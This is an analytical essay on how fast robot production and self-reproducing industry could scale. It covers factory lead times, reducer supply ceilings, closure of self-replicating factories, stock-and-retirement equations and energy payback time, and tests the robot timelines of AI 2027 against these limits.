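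Converting an old factory saves the time needed to construct a building, which helps most in the West, where a new plant takes two years or more. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American conversion takes six to ten months, and cite Ford's Louisville plant, which switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. In China, a new factory can be built about as fast as an old one can be converted, so conversion saves little time. Training workers needn't delay a new or converted factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, most of them without advanced skills, who could train during construction.

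The most relevant conversion is under way in Fremont, California, where Tesla has been replacing two car lines with a line for its humanoid robot, Optimus. According to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026), the plan in spring was to build the last cars in early May and the first robots in late July or August. Tesla reported in its second-quarter update that construction for Optimus began only after it had taken the old lines out of service, a step that a new factory doesn't need. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced "early production" on 21 October. That was five and a half months after Tesla built the last cars.

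But early production is far below full output. Most of a line for a million robots a year is in place, and Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate while Tesla works through different designs. Full output would then come at least 17 months after the last cars. Musk had explained in January that output follows an S-curve and rises more slowly when more of the parts and steps are new (Fortune, 2026). Almost everything in Optimus is new, and it has 10,000 unique parts. Musk's dates have often slipped, so 17 months is more likely to be too short than too long.

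A schedule should therefore split "factory finished" into at least two rows, one for the first unit and one for the full production rate. In the worked example, commissioning covers only the period up to the first robot.

### Waiting in a queue and building

A lead time includes both the time spent working on an order and the time the order spends waiting. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, but a buyer may wait years for one.

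The time an order spends in the queue is the number of orders ahead of it divided by the rate at which the supplier fills them. If a maker of presses completes ten a year and has 30 on order, a new customer waits three years, even if each press takes four months to build. A government could remove this wait for a robot factory by moving it to the front of the queue, but that works only for a few projects, because everyone else then waits longer. If a scenario has a hundred factories ordering presses at the same time, priority doesn't help. The press maker has to expand, and that expansion needs its own row.

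In the worked example, suppose 12 of the 18 months for tooling are spent waiting in a queue. If the factory skips the queue, the first robot from existing metal comes at month 15 instead of month 23, and the component plant joins the critical path. The first robot from new metal still comes at month 36.

Projects also have to wait for permits, and adding workers at the permit office would not always end the wait. Manalo recounts that Ecuador's government revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project in October 2025, four months after granting it, because farmers, local authorities and Indigenous groups had protested. Special zones without regulations, like those in *AI 2027*, could keep such disputes from holding up a project only if governments were willing to override local objections.

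### What unlimited labour cannot shorten

Under full automation, AI and robots could work around the clock and in any number. This would greatly shorten some steps but barely change how long others take.

Concrete has to harden, and the lining of a new furnace has to dry and heat up slowly. Kelley and Walker noted that a job that could use ten workers may have space for only five. A mine shaft is an extreme case, since crews can deepen it only from the bottom. Commissioning takes time because some faults appear only after the line has run for a while. This problem is worse in chip factories, where a wafer spends about three months in production. Engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see the effect on yield, the share of chips that work. Clever engineers need fewer rounds of trial and error and can run many experiments in parallel, but each round still takes about three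 months.

Each of these minimum times applies to a particular method, and another method may be faster. Kelley pointed out that a builder can buy quick-setting concrete. Producing lithium from brine in evaporation ponds means waiting more than a year for the brine to accumulate, according to the IEA, but newer processes extract the lithium directly, without ponds. A checker should therefore ask whether a scenario could avoid a slow step, how much energy and material the substitute would need, and whether it would lower quality.

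It helps to divide each duration into waiting, work and fixed time. The division below is invented. The last column assumes that all waiting disappears and work goes four times as fast, roughly the speedup crews get from working around the clock instead of 40 hours a week.

| Step | Months now | Waiting | Work | Fixed | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 30 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 9 |
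| Refining | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Component plant | 12 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Components | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Factory building | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Tooling | 18 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Commissioning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Assembly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers the first robot from new metal comes at month 13 instead of month 36. Even if the work took no time at all, it could not come before month 8. Fixed time makes up eight months of the critical path in every version, so it grows from less than a quarter of the total to more than half. An error that hardly mattered before then matters a lot: if the mine's fixed time is really eight months, the 13 months become 17. (In a self-reproducing industry these durations recur in every generation, so they also limit the growth rate.)

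The records offer considerable support for optimism about build times. Most of the 16 years for a copper mine are spent on exploration, studies and decisions, and much of the difference between Chinese and Western factories is not due to physical limits. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects production to grow faster than it has historically, because AI would help to manage construction and the first robots could build further factories day and night. Designers could also choose products that are quick to build. Epoch AI point to Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double in a matter of weeks in an economy with abundant robot labour.

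A sceptic can answer that nobody has a record of the fixed column. Project histories give total durations, and the part that labour cannot shorten becomes visible only when someone has removed everything else. The fastest car factories on record still took most of a year, even with plenty of money and government support. Unfamiliar products are also the ones that ramp up slowly, and they make up most of a scenario full of new robots and new mining machines. The optimist has the better case for familiar kinds of plant, where I-beams, presses and paint shops are well understood, but the sceptic has the better case for the first factory of a new kind.

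The timeline in *AI 2027* depends on how this disagreement is resolved. Its zones take six months to reach a million robots a month, the output of twelve lines like the one in Fremont. Tesla needed nearly as long just to get from its last cars to early production. The fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumes would cut Tesla's 17 months to three and a half, which would fit within the six. But dividing by five is valid only if nearly all of the 17 months are waiting and work. If six of them are fixed, the other 11 shrink to a little over two, and the line reaches its full rate after about eight months, in early 2029.

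## Finding the part that caps production

A robot factory that opens on schedule can still run short of parts. The test for this starts from a bill of materials, the list of everything that goes into one unit of a product. For each input on the list,

capacity ceiling = yearly supply of the input / amount needed per unit.

The input with the lowest ceiling caps production. An input's headroom is its ceiling divided by current output of the final product. The small chain described earlier already makes 100,000 robots a year. Copper has a ceiling of 150,000, so its headroom is 1.5, which means copper would allow production to grow to 1.5 times its current level. Motors have a ceiling of 100,000, so their headroom is 1, and production can't grow until that ceiling rises.

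### Epoch AI's estimates for robots

Denain and Rivière ran this test on real robots in April 2026, as one half of a larger estimate. They first extrapolated production, both at its recent pace and at the pace of past surges in demand, and then looked for what would limit it. For parts, they divided the world's yearly output of each major component by the number that one robot needs. The last column below gives their estimates for the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

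| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million a good central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | No final estimate |
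| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

They also extrapolate recent trends to 2031, which gives "a world with" about 75 million humanoids and 593 million wheeled robots. The 593 million must be a stock, because yearly output of wheeled robots would only reach about 110 million if it doubled every three and a half years. It should not be compared with the yearly rates in the table.

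Most parts turned out to be plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Bearings, batteries, wiring and small motion sensors are abundant too. The scarce parts are reducers. The bill of materials describes a fairly cheap humanoid without dexterous hands, which uses three types:

| Reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
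|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, or harmonic | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Dividing the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids set by planetary reducers by the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 gives a headroom of 31. Cycloidal reducers set the same ceiling, so doubling the supply of planetary reducers alone would not allow any more humanoids to be made.

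A headroom of 31 is only five doublings, or two and a half years at the recent pace, and some of it is already gone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026: 19,100 and more than 22,000 for the whole world, and more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Liao Yifan's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a fourth count, from the head of a Chinese industry body, of more than 40,000 from China. Doubling the lowest and highest counts gives annual rates of about 38,000 and 80,000, which leave a headroom of 13 and 6 respectively if the supply of reducers has not changed.

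Denain and Rivière expected growth to slow to one doubling every nine months and production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. At that rate, production would reach almost exactly 200,000 from the lowest starting count and about 400,000, close to the ceiling, from the highest.

### Why the ceiling is too high

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year holds only if humanoid makers get every planetary and cycloidal reducer in the world, but other buyers will still need some. If those buyers take three quarters of the planetary reducers, 750,000 are left for humanoids, and the ceiling falls to 125,000 a year.

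In a scenario with enormous demand for robots, humanoid makers could outbid most other buyers of reducers. But some of those buyers make the industrial arms that robot factories need. A plan that uses all the reducers for humanoids would leave the humanoid production lines short of arms.

Different kinds of robots also compete for the same parts. The ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds a year implies four planetary reducers each, so the 81,000 quadrupeds made in 2025 used over three times as many planetary reducers as the 16,000 humanoids did. At the high ends of the 2030 estimates, 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would each need 60 million planetary reducers, which together is 40 times the present supply. At the low ends, 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds would together need 21 times the present supply. Denain and Rivière think that supply could grow 10 to 30 times after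 a jump in demand. Each estimate fits within that range separately, but checking them separately counts the same supply twice. Combined demand fits within the range at the low ends of the estimates and exceeds it at the high ends.

The number of reducers per robot could also rise. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand, and if much of the industry copies it, the need for reducers could triple or more. Tripling it across all types would cut the ceiling to about 170,000. Reducers for fingers are also much smaller than the rest, so existing factories may not be able to supply them. Other designs use fewer actuators. According to The Robot Report, the robot maker Figure says its supply chain can scale to 100,000 robots or 3 million actuators. That is 30 actuators per robot, not far above the 22 reducers in the bill of materials.

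Robots may not need such elaborate hands. Warehouse work and light manufacturing mostly don't require full dexterity, and Denain and Rivière point out that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high precision with simple grippers and better software. A checker should still use the bill of materials for the robot in the scenario. If the scenario has robots repairing chip-making equipment by hand, the bill of materials for the cheap humanoid doesn't apply.

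### Why the ceiling is too low

A ceiling describes present supply, and suppliers expand when they expect orders. Reducers are easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and their factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any jump in demand. That would be enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a jump in demand, the 10- to 30-fold increase would allow 5 to 15 million.

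Some suppliers are already growing faster than that. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*, report that the Shanghai company EYOU Robot sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. At 22 to 30 joints per robot, a million joints would supply 33,000 to 45,000 humanoids, about as many as the lowest count implies for the whole year. This is one company's sales forecast, though, and the wider market seems to be growing more slowly. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts China's market for harmonic reducers at 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 and an expected 4.8 billion in 2026, a rise of 26%. The number of reducers may have risen faster than their value, since Chinese competition has been pushing down prices in this industry.

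Manufacturing methods can change too. At a robotics conference in Beijing in August 2026, the head of the parts maker Schaeffler's Chinese business said the company now stamps a reducer component that the industry usually makes by machining, which is slow in large volumes. He also complained that a single robot joint still takes dozens of bolts to assemble. Zhang Jiaxing (2026) reports both remarks in *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*.

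Designers can also avoid a scarce part. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises them to use motors, battery cells and other parts that factories already make in large numbers for consumer products, even if a custom part would fit better. Robot production then draws on the spare capacity of a much larger industry. But some parts have no such substitute. Zhang quotes a robot company executive who says that makers preparing for mass production often have to develop some components themselves because the market offers nothing suitable. World supply of such a part is zero, so the division gives a ceiling of zero, and the useful question is how long it would take to build the first factory for it.

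A ceiling is therefore most defensible as a limit on the next year or so, before new capacity can open. For later years, the checker has to multiply the ceiling by a growth factor and justify that factor.

### What runs out next

Expanding the scarcest input raises production only until another input limits it. The table below ranks the components by scarcity and shows how much the supply of each would have to grow to build 10 million humanoids a year.

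| Component | Humanoids a year from present supply | Increase needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure joint angles) | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws (which turn rotation into a straight push) | 1.5 million | 7 times |
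| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

Suppose a government pays for a 20-fold expansion of all three kinds of reducer and nothing else. The ceiling rises from 500,000 to 1.25 million humanoids a year, only two and a half times as many, because torque sensors and encoders then run out. By 5 million a year, all ten components have run out. For 10 to 30 times as many reducers to support 5 to 15 million humanoids, as claimed, manufacturers would also need 4 to 12 times as many torque sensors and somewhat more motors. Denain and Rivière suspect that their supply figures for the components below the reducers are too low, because manufacturers publish little, so the increases needed may be smaller.

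If the 12 million robots a year in *AI 2027* were all humanoids of this design, they would need 24 times the present supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers and at least two and a half times the supply of everything else in the table. The scenario's mix of machines lowers these numbers by an unknown amount. But machine tools and robotic arms also contain motors, screws and encoders, so a different mix would not eliminate the shortage.

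Even plentiful parts eventually cap production. With five cameras per robot, 7 billion cameras a year are enough for 1.4 billion robots. A scenario that ends with billions of robots also has to include growth in the camera industry, and probably in most other industries.

### When robots build the parts

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, though they expect them to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production have put many capable robots to work. Leaving them out seems right for the first ceiling, because extra robots supply labour, and a reducer maker that is short of grinding machines and factory space needs those first. Robots can help build both, but only after a delay.

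Over a longer period the omission matters a great deal, because a self-reproducing industry would make its own reducers, sensors and machine tools. How far it can escape the ceilings of the ordinary economy depends on its closure, the share of its own parts that it can make. If it has to import a fixed fraction m of what goes into its products, then

output ≤ imports / m.

An industry with 90% closure can produce at most ten times what it imports, and one with 96% closure at most 25 times. An industry at its limit can grow only as fast as its imports. Halving the imported fraction doubles the limit, so an industry that doubles every year can keep doubling for one more year if it raises its closure from 96% to 98%.

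A space factory described by the National Space Society would turn lunar material into about 100,000 tons of products a year, mostly parts for solar power satellites. Each year, the factory would need 4,400 tons of materials and components from Earth, and final assembly would need another 3,400. Ten times the output would require 78,000 tons a year from Earth, no matter how many robots worked on the Moon.

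### NASA's self-replicating factory

A NASA study group tried to remove this limit in the summer of 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the group's design. A 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. Robots then mine the surrounding soil, and the factory makes 100 tons of its own machinery per year, enough for a complete copy.

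The 100-ton mass and the one-year replication time were both assumptions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that 100 tons seemed within reach of NASA's rockets and that some equipment would not work well at a smaller scale. The group chose the replication time for similar reasons, then estimated the mass of each subsystem and got a total of 63 to 146 tons. That shows the assumptions were roughly consistent with the design, but it isn't evidence that the factory could copy itself in a year.

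The study says that output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", but its table counts these as working years and equates them with 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the lunar night. Reaching a million tons also depends on new machines helping with the next copy as soon as they are ready. If each factory works only on its own copy, the table gives 51,200 tons a year after the same 20 years. At that slower rate, output doubles every two calendar years.

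The group's treatment of closure is still useful. It asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, enough of each, and fast enough. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90 to 96% closure and relied on Earth for the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA group aimed to make 100% of materials and parts, and its design included a 7-ton chip plant. That plant is now out of date, because a single machine for printing the finest patterns on today's chips weighs well over 100 tons, more than the whole seed. A factory run by modern AI would therefore either import its chips or need a much larger seed.

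Even in the group's own figures, the last few percent of closure required processing far more lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that the factory could reach more than 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new machinery. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a design restricted to 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. They concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might well be cheaper. Importing would lower the cost per ton, but it would also bring back the limit on output.

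These figures cover only the chemical elements. A factory can have all the right elements and still be unable to make a ball bearing. Each part needs tools, and the tools have parts of their own, so the list of parts to make may grow long. Suppose making each kind of part requires, on average, r further kinds that are not yet on the list. A list that starts with N kinds grows to N(1 + r + r² + ...), which equals N / (1 − r) if r is less than 1. If the list starts with 1,000 kinds and r is 0.5, the industry has to make 2,000 kinds. If r is 0.9 it has to make 10,000, and if r is 1 or more the list never ends. On Earth the list does end, since human industry makes all its own machines, but nobody knows how small a complete industry can be. *Are self replicating machines feasible* recommends standard parts because reusing parts keeps r down.

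### Why tonnage is the wrong measure

Closure figures are usually based on mass, which can hide the imports that matter most. A 70-kilogram robot with 100 grams of imported chips has a closure of 99.86%. With the missing 0.14%, the formula gives a limit of about 700 tons of robots per ton of imported chips, and importing steel instead would not raise that limit.

In the model in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), an off-Earth industry grows only if its total new plant exceeds what wears out, and if local output plus imports cover replacement and growth in every essential class of equipment separately. Surplus steel therefore cannot make up for missing actuators or electronics. Suppose a site has 9,000 tonnes of steel structures and 1,000 tonnes of actuators, and in a year it makes another 9,000 tonnes of structures but only 100 tonnes of actuators. Ignoring wear, its mass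 grows by 91%, but its productive capacity grows by only about 10% because most of the new structures have no actuators to move them.

A factory can make all of a finished product and still depend on imports. Turyshev works through the example of a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes a year and replaces every finished import of one family of products. At full output, the plant still needs 16.1 tonnes a year of imported ingredients and support, including replacement parts for its power system. Counting only finished products would put its closure at 100%.

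He also shows how much depends on using realistic output. An earlier design for a robotic space industry started with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that could make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. If its printers run at a fifth of the planned speed, sunlight powers them 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output falls to 2.24 tonnes a year. The equipment then takes more than three years to make its own weight in parts, instead of under four months. The first two changes are within the range the original design considered. The equivalent mistake in a bill of materials is to use a factory's nameplate capacity as the supply figure instead of the number of good parts it delivers.

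A more promising approach is to begin with low closure and raise it as the industry grows. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years, starting with equipment that cannot fully copy itself. The industry ends up with 156 to 40,000 tonnes of equipment, depending on the assumptions. An industry can keep growing on constant imports by raising closure, but if output doubles every year, the imported share has to halve every year, for instance from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%. If the industry learns to make the easy parts first, each halving is harder than the last.

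A self-reproducing industry on Earth would have a much easier start, because it could buy its chips and bearings from existing factories. If it starts by using 1% of the world's supply of some part and doubles every year, it will need the entire supply after 6.6 years. If it starts with 10%, it will reach that point in 3.3 years. A stockpile that would last ten years at the present rate of use lasts only three if use doubles every year.

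## Counting what is built, in service and worn out

Even a factory with all the parts it needs adds fewer robots to the workforce than it makes, because old robots wear out. For any stock,

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + additions − retirements.

The same equation works for factories, power plants and stockpiles of copper. A simulation of a build-out chain is mostly one such equation per stock, calculated year by year.

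### Five years of doubling

The table below continues the small chain that makes 100,000 robots a year and has 200,000 at work. It assumes that parts are plentiful, a new factory takes a year to build, and the owners start enough factories each year to double their capacity. A fifth of the robots in service at the start of a year retire during that year, which gives an average life of five years. At the end of year 5, customers have all the robots they want. Capacity is in thousands of robots a year, and all other figures are in thousands.

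| Year | Capacity under construction | Capacity in operation | Robots made | Robots retired | In service at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 260 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 52 | 408 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 82 | 726 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 145 | 1,381 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 276 | 2,705 |
| 6 | 0 | 3,200 | 541 | 541 | 2,705 |

The factory's capacity doubles every year from the start, but the number of robots in service grows by only 30% in year 1 and 57% in year 2. It doesn't come close to doubling until year 5, when it grows by 96%. Growth is slow at first because the factory starts out making only half as many robots a year as are already in service.

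Leaving out the retirement column would give 3.3 million robots in service after five years instead of 2.7 million. Assuming instant delivery causes a larger error. If every factory produced from the year its construction began, the chain would make 6.2 million robots in five years instead of 3.1 million, because overlooking a one-year delay in a chain that doubles every year doubles every later figure.

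Finished products also take time to reach their users. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025), a survey of the solar industry from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, puts world production of solar modules in 2024 at about 700 gigawatts (GW) and new installations at 602 GW. The rest were presumably in warehouses, in transit or used to replace old panels. Counting all production as additions would overstate the growth of the stock by about a sixth.

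### The production that a growth claim needs

Scenarios often state how fast a stock grows but not how much the factories make. The missing figure follows from the stock equation. If a stock S grows at a rate g, it gains gS a year. If its members last L years on average, S/L of them retire each year. Production has to cover both:

P = (g + 1/L) S.

For a stock that doubles every year, g is 0.693. With a five-year life, 1/L is 0.2, so P is about 0.89 S. A million robots in service then require factories that make about 890,000 a year, and both numbers have to double every year.

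| Doubling time | Average life | Production needed per year | Factories idle if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 1.19 S | 58% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 0.89 S | 78% |
| 1 year | 10 years | 0.79 S | 87% |
| 3 years | 5 years | 0.43 S | 54% |
| 20 years | 5 years | 0.23 S | 15% |

Wear matters less when growth is fast, because most of the robots are new. *AI 2027* implies that 100 million robots will have been built by the autumn of 2031. If each lasts five years, about 83 million of them are still working at that point, and the number in service reaches 100 million only about three months later.

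The formula assumes that a robot is equally likely to fail at any age. If every robot instead lasts exactly five years, production has to be only 0.72 S. Fewer robots retire in that case because the stock has doubled every year, so those retiring now were built when production was a thirty-second of its present level. Most real machines probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

### When growth stops

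Once customers have enough robots, the factories only have to replace the ones that wear out. If robots last five years, that takes 0.2 S a year, but the factories can make 0.89 S, so about 78% of their capacity would be idle.

In year 6 of the simulation the idle share is 83%, since the factories that were under construction in year 5 open just as demand disappears. Had the owners cancelled them in time, it would have been 66%. (The formula's figure lies in between because it treats growth as smooth, whereas the table adds new factories once a year.)

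If all robots last exactly five years, the slump is much deeper at first. Replacement begins at 3% of capacity, then doubles every year as larger batches wear out. After five years the factories are briefly busy again, and then the cycle repeats. In practice lifetimes vary, which would smooth this out, but replacement would still start well below its long-run average.

Many of the robots in a self-reproducing industry build factories, so they too would have no work when nobody needed new factories. Their owners might let them wear out without replacing them.

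### Would anyone build factories that soon stand idle?

Suppose the market will eventually hold K robots with five-year lives. Once it is full, the industry needs only enough capacity to replace worn-out robots, which is 0.2 K a year. With yearly doubling, the industry reaches that capacity two years and two months before the market is full, and every factory that opens afterwards is surplus. On average, the surplus factories run for about ten months before demand stops growing.

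An owner who foresees this will build only if ten months of sales pay for the factory. They might early in a boom, since Forethought's estimate that a robot earns back its price in five months implies that buyers would pay far more than the robot costs to make. But the most valuable jobs get robots first, so the last few million robots will probably sell for much less than the first few million.

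If the owners never build a surplus factory, capacity stops growing when the market is 22% full. After that, the factories make 0.2 K robots a year, and a growing share of them only replace old ones. The stock takes ten years to go from 22% to 90% of K, whereas continued doubling would have taken two. Growth can therefore slow long before the market is full, even with no shortage of parts or labour.

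Recent experience with clean energy suggests that companies are not that cautious. Clean Investment Monitor, which tracks spending on clean technology, finds that the world's factories for solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric vehicles could make more than the world bought in 2025. The excess capacity was mostly in China, and it held back investment in new factories. Investment in these industries peaked in 2023 and then fell. According to the IEA's *Recent trends*, meeting demand over the next ten years would take only 40% of the peak yearly investment if governments keep to their stated policies.

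The world's installed solar capacity is already growing more slowly in percentage terms. pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports that the world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025, 12% more than the year before. *Photovoltaics Report* puts installed capacity at the start of that year at 2,157 GW, so the stock grew by about 28%. If yearly additions keep growing at 12%, the stock's growth rate will fall to about 18% by 2030, even though the industry will add a record amount of capacity every year.

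Three things could keep a robot boom going longer than this. Governments in an arms race may pay for factories that no private owner would build. Factories run by general-purpose robots may be able to switch to another product when demand for the first is met. And the market may have no fixed size for a long time, as in *AI 2027*, where robots are continually needed to build more industry, eventually in space. A scenario that continues doubling up to the last year before saturation should state which of these it relies on.

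### Power plants that have to power their own growth

Building a power plant takes energy, which the plant then has to earn back. Its energy payback time, E, is the time it needs to generate as much energy as its owners spent on making and installing it. If a power source grows at g, its owners add g times the existing capacity each year, and each addition costs E years of its own output. So

share of output spent on growth = gE.

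*Can we 'afford' storage?* (Dale, Barnhart and Benson, 2013) credits this relation to a 1981 paper by D. P. Grimmer. With a payback time E of one year and yearly doubling, growth takes 69% of the output. Replacing worn-out plants adds E/L, which raises the share to 74% for panels that last 20 years. Growth takes all the output when g equals 1/E, so a power source that supplies its own growth cannot double faster than once every 0.693 E, or a little over eight months for a payback time of one year.

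The solar industry has been past this limit. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University added up the energy that the industry used and produced from 2000 onwards (Golden 2013, *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*). Around 2008 the industry used 75% more energy than its panels generated, and most of the energy it used came from fossil fuels. In 2012 the panels probably generated more than the industry used, for the first time since the boom began. That surplus was a flow. The industry still had an accumulated energy deficit from earlier years, which is a stock, and Dale and Benson expected it to make up that deficit between 2015 and 2020.

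A follow-up paper, *Can we afford storage?* (Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson, 2014), broke solar power down by technology and added wind. Wind farms used 5 to 20% of their output for growth, while solar ranged from about 20% to more than 100%. Two kinds of panel exceeded 100%. One was CIGS, a thin-film panel with a payback time of 1.05 years, whose installed capacity had grown by 114% in a year. Multiplying those two numbers gives 120%, but this leaves out the power that new panels generate during the year. With the continuous rate g, which is ln(2.14) or 0.76, the share is 80%, so CIGS has a surplus. The other kind, single-crystal silicon, had a payback time of 2.03 years and growth of 65%. Its share falls from 132% to 102%, which is a small deficit. When growth is this fast, using the yearly percentage instead of g can change whether a chain passes.

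Payback times have since fallen. *Photovoltaics Report* gives 0.9 years for a system in southern Europe and 1.1 years in the north. The 2026 edition, by Philipps and Warmuth, still gives about a year. Each doubling of total production has cut the payback time by 15.7%. If that continues, three more doublings would bring it to 0.6 years, and doubling every year would then take 42% of output instead of 69%.

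The table applies gE to several payback times, leaving out replacement. Solar capacity grew by about 27% a year from 2014 to 2024.

| Power source | Payback time | Share at 27% growth | Share at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, 2012 | 0.34 years | 8% | 24% |
| Solar today | 1 year | 24% | 69% |
| Solar today with a day of batteries | 1.37 years | 33% | 95% |
| Multi-crystalline silicon panels, 2012 | 1.46 years | 35% | 101% |
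| Single-crystal silicon panels, 2012 | 2.03 years | 49% | 141% |

Solar power generated nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to IEA figures in TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV Leads Global Energy Supply Growth For 1st Time*. About a quarter of that would have supplied the energy needed for the year's expansion, an amount the world can easily provide. A scenario with yearly doubling leaves much less electricity to spare, particularly if datacentres and robots also need it.

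The third row uses the 2014 estimate of the energy needed to make batteries, and that energy has probably fallen since. The row shows why a payback time for panels alone is too optimistic. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) points out that the usual payback time of 0.9 to 1.1 years covers only the installation, and that storage, grid connections and backup plants require more energy. Robots that worked only in daylight could do without most of the storage, but each would do less work.

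The way studies convert fuel to electricity is also a problem. *Photovoltaics Report* assumes that power plants turn 35% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so it counts each unit of solar electricity as nearly three units of fuel. That is reasonable while solar panels replace power from fuel-burning plants. But in an industry that runs entirely on its own panels, the panels would also have to supply the heat that furnaces now get from burning fuel, and a unit of electricity makes only about one unit of heat. If half the energy that goes into a panel today were fuel for heat (an invented share), a payback time of one year would become 1.9 years, and doubling the panels every year would take 134% of their energy output.

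This may also explain why published figures disagree. University of Michigan (2026) gives silicon panels a return of 7.2 to 11.4 times the energy invested, while *Photovoltaics Report* gives twenty times for a system in Sicily. Most of the gap would disappear if the Michigan figures compare electricity directly with fuel, since 35% of twenty is seven.

A small power source can still grow faster than 1/E by using energy from elsewhere, as solar did before 2012. The limit applies once the source is so large that the rest of the world can no longer supply the extra energy its growth requires.

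### Robots made by people and robots made by robots

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, apply the stock equation to humanoid robots. They separate production that people organise from production to which the robots themselves contribute. In its simplest form, their equation is

change in stock per year = M + rS − S/L,

where M is what human-run industry makes and r is the number of new robots a year that each existing robot contributes, through all the mines and factories it works in. Zaccone and colleagues also let r rise or fall as the stock grows.

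Without M, the stock grows only if r is greater than 1/L, which means each robot has to contribute more than one new robot over its life. If r is lower, robots can still raise the total by replacing some of those that wear out. Suppose people make a million robots a year, each lasting five years. If robots make none, the stock levels off at 5 million. If each robot contributes 0.1 new robots a year, it levels off at 10 million.

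Zaccone and colleagues model human-organised production by fitting a curve through two points, 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050. They then ask when the robots would outnumber people.

| Assumption about robot-made production | Humanoids equal people |
|---|---|
| None | Not by 2100 (4 billion humanoids, 10.2 billion people) |
| Adds 4% a year, net of wear, from 2050 | About 2090 |
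| The same, with productivity rising slightly as the stock grows | About 2083 |
| The same, with productivity falling slightly | About 2100 |
| Adds 27% a year, net of wear, from 2035 | 2050 |

The last row is a stress test, with its growth rate chosen to produce a crossover in 2050. Without a separate robot-made part, that crossover would require growth of 73.5% a year for 25 years.

These dates depend heavily on the anchors. The 2025 figure is a rough estimate, and the 2050 figure comes from a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley. The shape of the path between them comes from the bank's scenario for the United States. A good fit to this path is therefore no evidence that the path is right. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a range of 300 million to 2 billion humanoids in 2050.

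A simplified version shows how much that range matters. If the stock grows at a g of 0.046 after 2050, 1 billion humanoids grow to match 10.2 billion people in 2100. Starting from 2 billion, they do so in 2085, and from 300 million, in about 2126. If the stock doubles every year, the same range shifts the date by less than three years. Errors in the starting stock matter much less in a fast scenario, where most of the error in the date comes from the growth rate.

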